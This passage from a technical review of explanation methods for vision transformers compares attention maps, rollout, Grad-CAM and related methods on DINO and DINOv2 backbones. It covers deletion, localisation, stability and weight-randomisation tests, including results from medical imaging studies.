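| DINOv2 with registers | 53.7 | 74.0 | 55.5 |

DINOv2's maps outlined objects best, although the models also differ in their training images. Registers made the maps look clearer, but on ImageNet they raised the overlap by only 1.4 points and lowered pixel accuracy by about 2 points.

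Model size made a larger difference. Among DINOv2 models with registers, the overlap on ImageNet was 65.6% for the base model, 53.7% for the large one and 55.6% for the giant. The fall from base to large fits Lappe and Giese's finding that the patch-only output stops matching the full output in larger models. But the giant model's output depends more on registers than the large model's, and its maps still outline objects slightly better, so the quality of the outline is a poor measure of how much the patches contribute.

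Nozawa and colleagues also trained DINOv2 to make its heads attend to different places. For a random box in each image, they selected the five heads with the most attention inside it, switched off the other eleven in the last layer, and trained the output to match the teacher's output for that box alone. A second loss did the same for the area outside the box. After this training, individual heads concentrated on smaller areas, and the overlap on ImageNet rose from 63.7% to 67.3% for a large model trained from scratch. Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

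An image-search experiment gives more direct evidence on whether a head's attention shows what it contributes. For each object in a query image, the researchers kept only the two heads with the most attention on it and searched with the resulting embedding. If those heads mainly contributed information about that object, the search should find more images that contain it. On COCO, precision over the first 100 results rose from 54.2% to 55.2% with standard DINOv2 training and from 52.7% to 55.9% with the new losses.

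Choosing heads by their attention moved the embedding in the expected direction, but only slightly in the standard model. The skip connection may partly explain why the shift was small, because it keeps information about the whole image even when most heads are turned off. The standard model's heads also attend to similar areas, so choosing two of them may not isolate one object.

### From the embedding to a prediction

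A complete account of what shapes the embedding wouldn't explain every classifier trained on it. In the four-photograph example, the registers account for most of the differences between embeddings, but a probe with weights (1,0) separates dogs from boats using only what the patches supplied. A probe with weights (0,1) separates day from night using only what the registers supplied. Both probes have the same attention map, which can be informative only for the probe that separates dogs from boats.

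Some classifiers also use more than the class token. The standard probe for DINOv2 reads the class token z together with the average m of the final patch tokens, so the logit is

y = w₁·z + w₂·m + b

The class token's last-layer attention affects only the first term, w₁·z. If w₁·z is 3 and w₂·m is 7, a map of that attention is irrelevant to most of the logit.

Baxevanakis and colleagues trained some probes on the class token and the patch average, and others on the patch average and four registers. Replacing the class token with the registers lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.3% to 81.6% for the small model, from 85.1% to 83.4% for the base model, and by 0.04 points for the large model. Almost all the class information is therefore available in the patch average and registers. The standard probe may still rely heavily on the class token, but a user can check this for any image by computing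 the class-token and patch-average terms separately.

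## Testing heat maps for faithfulness, localisation and stability

Deletion, localisation and stability tests measure different properties, and a poor explanation can score well on any one of them. In a benchmark of 13 heat-map methods, attention rollout gave the most stable maps on a standard vision transformer, but the brightest point of its maps fell inside the labelled object's box hardly more often than a random point would.

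### Deletion and unfamiliar images

A deletion test is meant to show which parts of an image the output depends on. But covering part of a photograph with black squares gives the network an image unlike anything in its training data, so its output may change because of the squares rather than the content they hide.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters. They used a classifier with a DINOv3 backbone that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in order of heat-map score and, separately, in random order, and recorded the average confidence over each deletion. A lower average means that confidence fell sooner.

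Three of the four replacements were a black value, a white value and the scan's own lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, removes a patch from the attention computation, so no other token can attend to it. HiResCAM, listed in the table, is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each token by its own gradient, without averaging the gradients first.

| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
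|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order scores about as well as any method, probably because the first few patches ruin the prediction wherever they are. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan, the score averaged over the three classes would be exactly 1/3, and all the scores with black patches are close to that. With attention masking, the gap between the random order and the best methods is much larger, so the test can distinguish a useful map from a useless one.

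Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout, which swap places but have overlapping 95% confidence intervals whichever replacement is used. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a map should explain the model's output even when that output is wrong.

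Attention masking works only for transformers, and a network trained on complete images may still not cope well with missing patches. Another remedy is to retrain the network on images with those regions deleted. Poolpol and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of this kind, in which several methods did hardly better than random rankings. However, retraining produces a different network from the one the user wanted to explain.

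A random order also helps check published scores. Restoring patches in random order is the same as deleting them in random order and reading the curve backwards, so the areas under the insertion and deletion curves should be about equal if both tests use the same replacement for missing patches. With attention masking, Poolpol and colleagues measured 0.512 for random deletion and 0.505 for random insertion. If a map's deletion score is clearly higher than its insertion score, its ranking is probably worse than a random one.

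### Localisation and central blobs

Nishankar and colleagues published the benchmark of 13 methods in August 2026. They tested eight backbones on images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. Their pointing game uses the tightest box around the object as the target. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points scored about 0.61. Always choosing the centre of the image would probably score higher.

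On ViT-B/16, a base-size transformer with 16-pixel patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.93 in the pointing game. Nishankar and colleagues then measured the share of the map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's share was 0.56, so 44% lay outside the object. A uniform map would get 0.18, the average share of the image that the objects fill.

Together, the objects fill less than a third of the area of their boxes, so a hit in the pointing game can easily land on background. On the Swin transformer, Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game, but only 0.51 of the score in its heat maps was on the object.

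The outline test can penalise correct scores, because Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every score before they evaluate a map. A patch with −4 therefore counts as much as a patch with 4, and a method loses points when it correctly marks part of the background as evidence against the class. Grad-CAM is unaffected because it has no negative scores.

### Stability and maps that ignore the image

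To test stability, Nishankar and colleagues made three slightly altered copies of each image and recorded the largest change in the map, a measure called Max-Sensitivity. Lower values mean a more stable map. A method that produced the same map for every image would get a perfect score of 0.

Rollout scored 0.090 on ViT-B/16, against 1.939 for Grad-CAM. But its pointing-game score was only 0.64, and its maps were nearly flat. Rollout, RISE (which hides random parts of the image) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) were the three most stable methods on this backbone and had the least concentrated maps. A nearly flat map has little variation that a small change to the image could disturb.

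Grad-CAM's score of 1.939 is also uncertain. In a rerun on 100 images with different software, it scored 0.27. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer, although they describe the layer as the same in both runs (the last block's input normalisation). With the lower score, rollout is three times as stable as Grad-CAM instead of more than twenty times.

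Averages can hide what happens on most images. In the rerun, Grad-CAM++ had a mean of 18.1 on ViT-B/16 but a median of 2.0, because the worst image scored 523. Nishankar and colleagues trace this to division by a number close to zero. In the formula given earlier, the coefficient 1/(2 + g·S_k) grows without limit as g·S_k approaches −2. If the features come out of a ReLU, S_k can't be negative, and Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients, so the denominator is at least 2. In a transformer, patch tokens can have negative entries, so the denominator can approach zero.

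A faithful heat map can be unstable, because a small change to the image may make a probe rely on the water instead of the boat, and the map then has to change too. Stability is desirable only when the output and the evidence for it stay the same.

*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to 2024 work by Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues add noise to an image, remove the noise with a diffusion model (a network that generates images by removing noise) and then compute the heat map. They call the resulting networks "faithful" vision transformers, but their definition requires only that the map's highest-ranked entries and the prediction change little when the image changes a little. Kurek and colleagues would call such a network robust rather than faithful. The fixed circle would meet the requirement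 for the map.

Kurek and colleagues repeated part of the original study. They made tiny pixel changes to each image, chosen to mislead the network, then turned the heat maps into masks and measured their overlap with the true object and background. Both transformers were trained on labelled images.

| Method | ViT | ViT, denoised | DeiT | DeiT, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention map | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
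| Rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Chefer's 2020 method | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Denoising helped all four methods on ViT, but on DeiT it made raw attention worse and hardly affected rollout. The general trend matched the original study, although several scores without denoising were much lower. Grad-CAM's overlap, for example, was 0.42, compared with 0.58 in the original. Kurek and colleagues had only an outdated version of the code, which may explain the difference. Denoising also increased running time more than tenfold in some cases.

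The overlap scores measure localisation under attack, but not how much a map changed or whether that change matched a change in what the network relied on.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a check that needs no labelled objects. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the network learned. For example, the gradient of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with respect to x is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights do.

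Adebayo and colleagues use two checks to test whether a heat map depends on what the network has learned. The first randomises the weights all at once, in a cascade from the output back towards the image, or one layer at a time with the others intact. The second retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to the network's weights and training data. Their fine detail can therefore look convincing whatever the network has learned, just as an edge detector can trace a dog neatly without using the network at all.

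When a probe reads a frozen backbone, the cascade starts with the probe. Randomising the probe leaves raw attention maps, rollout, Eigen-CAM and LaFAM unchanged because none of them uses it, so they fail the check as explanations of the probe's decision. They can still pass when the tester randomises the backbone. Caron and colleagues made a comparison that amounts to a rough version of this check. Attention maps overlapped objects far better after DINO training than with random weights, so these maps depend on what DINO learned.

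Randomising one part at a time can also reveal what a map leaves out. For example, randomising only the last block's value matrices changes the embedding but not the raw attention map.

Whether a class activation map passes a test that randomises the probe's weights may depend on the image. Suppose a dog's location has the feature vector (4,3) and a wall's location has (1,1). A trained probe with weights (1,0) gives the map (4,1), and a random probe with weights (0,1) gives (3,1). Both maps peak at the dog because both features are stronger there. The maps are similar because of the image and the backbone, even though the method does use the probe's weights.

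*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of a sanity check depends on the task and the images. In one experiment, each image contained a shape and a digit. One network learned to predict the shape and another the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. A fair test of a probe should likewise use images with several objects, so that a map for the wrong class can highlight a different object.

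Shuffling the labels takes little compute with a self-supervised backbone, since only the probe needs retraining. But the backbone never used labels, so this check can't be used to test whether a map reflects the backbone's training.

Passing these checks is necessary for an explanation but far from sufficient. A method that used the weights to generate random noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its transformer, HiT, changed a lot when the weights were random, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

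### How far benchmark rankings transfer

All eight backbones in the August 2026 benchmark are ImageNet classifiers from timm, a library of vision models. Nishankar and colleagues leave DINOv2 and MAE to future work, so their results apply to DINO only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for how a method works, since DINO's base model has the same architecture as ViT-B/16. It is weaker for the scores, because attention maps overlap objects much better after DINO training than after training with labels. Rollout might therefore score above 0.64 on DINO.

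Even among these classifiers, the rankings of methods by localisation agreed poorly between backbones. The average rank correlation between two backbones was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Grad-CAM, for instance, scored 0.98 in the pointing game on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT, which uses a simplified form of attention.

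Part of the disagreement may be noise. All 33 pointing-game scores for three backbones (PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT) are multiples of 0.02. This would be normal for a sample of 50 images but extremely unlikely for the 1,000 images the paper describes. If some scores come from a smaller sample, their rankings are less certain and the true agreement could be higher than 0.35. The ViT-B/16 scores don't show this pattern.

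The benchmark's main test of faithfulness, Faithfulness Correlation, was even less informative. Nishankar and colleagues altered 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlated the pixels' total heat-map score with the change in the output. The average correlations were between −0.072 and 0.085 for every combination of method and backbone, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

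The methods may still differ in faithfulness. The 224 pixels make up less than 0.5% of the image, so altering them may hardly change the output. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, chance alone also makes a correlation vary by about 0.23, which is close to the spread Nishankar and colleagues found between images. They limit their conclusion to these settings, and larger regions and more repetitions might reveal differences between the methods.

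### Seven methods on a frozen DINO backbone

In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods, including their own, also called DAVE, on a self-supervised backbone. They froze DINO's base model with 16-pixel patches and trained a linear probe on the class token with cross-entropy.

DAVE treats each layer as a matrix that multiplies the layer's input, although the matrix itself depends on that input. For example, one common activation function multiplies its input x by a gate σ(x). At x = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The gradient is 1.09 because changing x also changes the gate, so gradient times input gives 2.18, more than the output. DAVE keeps only the gate, and 0.88 times 2 recovers the output. In an attention step, DAVE likewise holds the attention weights fixed and leaves out the effect of the keys.

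DAVE then repeats the calculation for 50 altered copies of the image, with small rotations, shifts and noise. It realigns the results with the original image, averages them and multiplies them by the pixel values. This removes grid patterns that come from cutting the image into patches. It also gives DAVE an advantage in any stability test, because the average already covers many small changes to the image.

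The table gives the results for DINO. The grid test used 500 two-by-two grids, for which a map that ignores the class averages 25%.

| Method | Grid pointing game | Energy pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 37.0% | 72.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 33.1% | 70.9% |
| LeGrad | 29.0% | 82.3% |
| AttnLRP | 37.5% | 76.0% |
| Chefer's 2020 method | 50.0% | 81.6% |
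| DAVE | 51.3% | 83.4% |

LeGrad, which sums gradients with respect to each layer's attention weights, comes second in the energy pointing game and last in the grid pointing game. It finds the one labelled object in an ordinary photograph well but barely separates the classes in a grid. A user who saw only the energy score could easily mistake its heat maps for good explanations of why the probe chose a class.

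DAVE leads Chefer's method by 1.3 points in the grid test, and the DAVE paper gives no confidence intervals. The choice of probe loss made a much larger difference than this in Gairola and colleagues' tests, where Chefer's method with a softmax probe scored 31% on DINO, compared with 50% in the DAVE paper. The two studies may differ in their test images, probe training or version of Chefer's method, so a user shouldn't compare scores across papers.

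On DINO, Wróbel and colleagues measured an advantage for DAVE only in localisation. They also judge its DINO maps to be sharper and more coherent than the others, based on example images. They ran their deletion test on transformers trained with labels, not on DINO, and DAVE kept the class probability most stable when they deleted the least important pixels first.

### Grad-CAM and attention on medical images

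Two medical imaging studies disagree about Grad-CAM. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found it worse than raw attention maps and Chefer's 2020 method. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) recommends it, especially for DINO. Both studies fine-tuned their models on medical images, so neither tested Grad-CAM on a frozen backbone.

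Chung and colleagues started from four versions of a base-size transformer. One had random weights, and the other three were pre-trained on ImageNet, one each with labels, DINO and MAE. The random version was also trained on the medical images, so comparing it with the others is not a randomisation check. Medical experts drew boxes around the diseased area in 50 images from each of four datasets. The table gives the scores for the models that started from DINO, with the pointing-game score first and the overlap of boxes second.

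| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Raw attention map | Chefer's 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 76% / 0.38 | 68% / 0.54 | 86% / 0.63 |
| Breast tumours | 10% / 0.03 | 52% / 0.07 | 40% / 0.08 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 72% / 0.32 | 96% / 0.43 | 90% / 0.48 |
| Bone abnormalities | 78% / 0.35 | 90% / 0.41 | 86% / 0.52 |

Raw attention did better in the pointing game on three datasets, but Chefer's method had the better overlap on all four. With 50 images, a 4-point difference is only two images. To measure overlap, Chung and colleagues drew the smallest box around the brightest 5% of pixels. One bright spot in a far corner can stretch this box across the image and greatly lower the score, even if most of the map lies on the disease.

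Averaged over the four datasets, raw attention scored about 77% in the pointing game for models that started from DINO, 73% for MAE, 62% for training with labels and 63% for random weights. The order varied between datasets, and Chung and colleagues conclude that DINO doesn't reliably give better maps than the other kinds of pre-training.

A model could score highly without being a good classifier. On the oesophagus images, the attention maps of the model trained from scratch scored highest in the pointing game, at 98%, but its accuracy was only 69%, compared with about 85% for the others. The boxes in this dataset are large, which makes hits easy. Chung and colleagues recommend using exact outlines in future tests. They also warn that a model may rely on misleading cues outside the diseased area, in which case a map that agrees with the experts misrepresents what the model used.

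Barekatain and Glocker used deletion and insertion instead of boxes to compare Grad-CAM with gradient-weighted rollout on microscope images of blood cells and on breast ultrasound images. The table gives the deletion score first (lower is better) and the insertion score second (higher is better).

| Images and model | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ViT | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
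| Blood cells, DeiT | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.45 |
| Blood cells, DINO | 0.27 / 0.75 | 0.36 / 0.45 |
| Blood cells, Swin | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, ViT | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Ultrasound, DeiT | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, DINO | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, Swin | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.50 |

One study reports that Grad-CAM outperforms gradient-weighted rollout on all four architectures. The scores support this for DINO and DeiT, but on ViT and Swin, Grad-CAM had a worse deletion score than rollout for both kinds of image. On blood cells with Swin, Grad-CAM's deletion score was far above its insertion score, so it probably ranked image regions worse than a random order would. Computing Grad-CAM from an unsuitable layer could cause this.

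For DINO, the evidence favouring Grad-CAM over gradient-weighted rollout is fairly good, because both methods were tested on the same network and all four comparisons agree. The paper's conclusion that DINO is the most explainable of the four models is less secure, because each score depends on the network's confidence and how well it handles missing pixels. The models also range from tiny to base size, and the study has no random-order baseline for any of them.

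Barekatain and Glocker's other evidence is visual. They describe the Grad-CAM maps as focused and the rollout maps as scattered. In one example, DINO misclassified a monocyte (a type of white blood cell) as an immature granulocyte, and the map was bright around the nucleus. They suggest that the model misread the nucleus's shape and granularity. The map alone can't show whether the model responded to shape, colour or texture, and they didn't alter the nucleus to test this. Chung and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such examples, because choosing suitable images can make any of their three methods look good or bad.

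Both studies can be right about what they measured, since a map that misses the experts' box may still show what the model used. The studies may also have used different versions of Grad-CAM. Chung and colleagues applied it to the "final self-attention layer", which could mean they weighted the heads' attention maps instead of the patch tokens. Barekatain and Glocker tested neither raw attention nor Chefer's method.

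Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking to compare Grad-CAM with attention maps on their breast MRI classifier. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.336, compared with 0.407 for raw attention and 0.413 for rollout (lower is better). To test how much of this advantage came from class information, they averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes and used absolute gradients. Grad-CAM then scored 0.475, worse than both attention maps, and gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.409, about the same as the attention maps. Class information therefore seems to explain much of the advantage, although Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that averaging is the best way to remove that information.

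These results also complicate the case against averaging gradients. HiResCAM preserves differences in attention that Grad-CAM loses by averaging gradients, but its deletion score was worse, at 0.417 against Grad-CAM's 0.336. This may be because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, whereas deletion removes a whole patch.

Poolpol and colleagues say their two best methods, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout, are consistent with Barekatain and Glocker's results. But Barekatain and Glocker tested only these two, so their study can't confirm that other methods are worse. On the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, so a viewer would probably not have picked it as the most faithful.

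### Choosing tests for a claim

The right tests depend on what the user wants to claim about the map.

| Claim | Tests to combine |
|---|---|
| The map finds the object. | Measure the share of the map inside exact outlines. Compare it with a uniform map and a fixed central blob. |
| The embedding depends on the highlighted regions. | Delete the highlighted patches and, in a separate run, equally many random patches. Compare how far the embedding moves. Randomise the backbone. |
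| The probe relies on these regions for a class. | Run deletion and insertion on the probe's logit with at least two replacements and a random order. Add the grid pointing game, and randomise the probe. |
| The map is reliable under small changes to the image. | Measure stability on copies that leave the output almost unchanged. Compare it with a fixed map, and repeat the deletion test on the copies. |
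| One method is better than another. | Use the same backbone, probe, layer and target for both. Report medians and confidence intervals. |

The tests in the first two rows are enough for DINO's raw attention map if the user only wants to find objects or explain the embedding. A claim about a class needs the third row, where the map fails when the user randomises the probe. Grad-CAM can pass the randomisation test, but the user still has to run the deletion test on the backbone and layer being used, because Grad-CAM's deletion results varied so much between networks.

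If a map does well in deletion but badly in localisation, the probe may rely on the background, as in the example of the boat and the water. The user can check this by replacing the background and recording the logit. If a map does well in localisation but no better than a random order in deletion, it may only outline the object. The user should first try another replacement for the deleted patches, because black patches made even the best maps in the breast MRI study look random.
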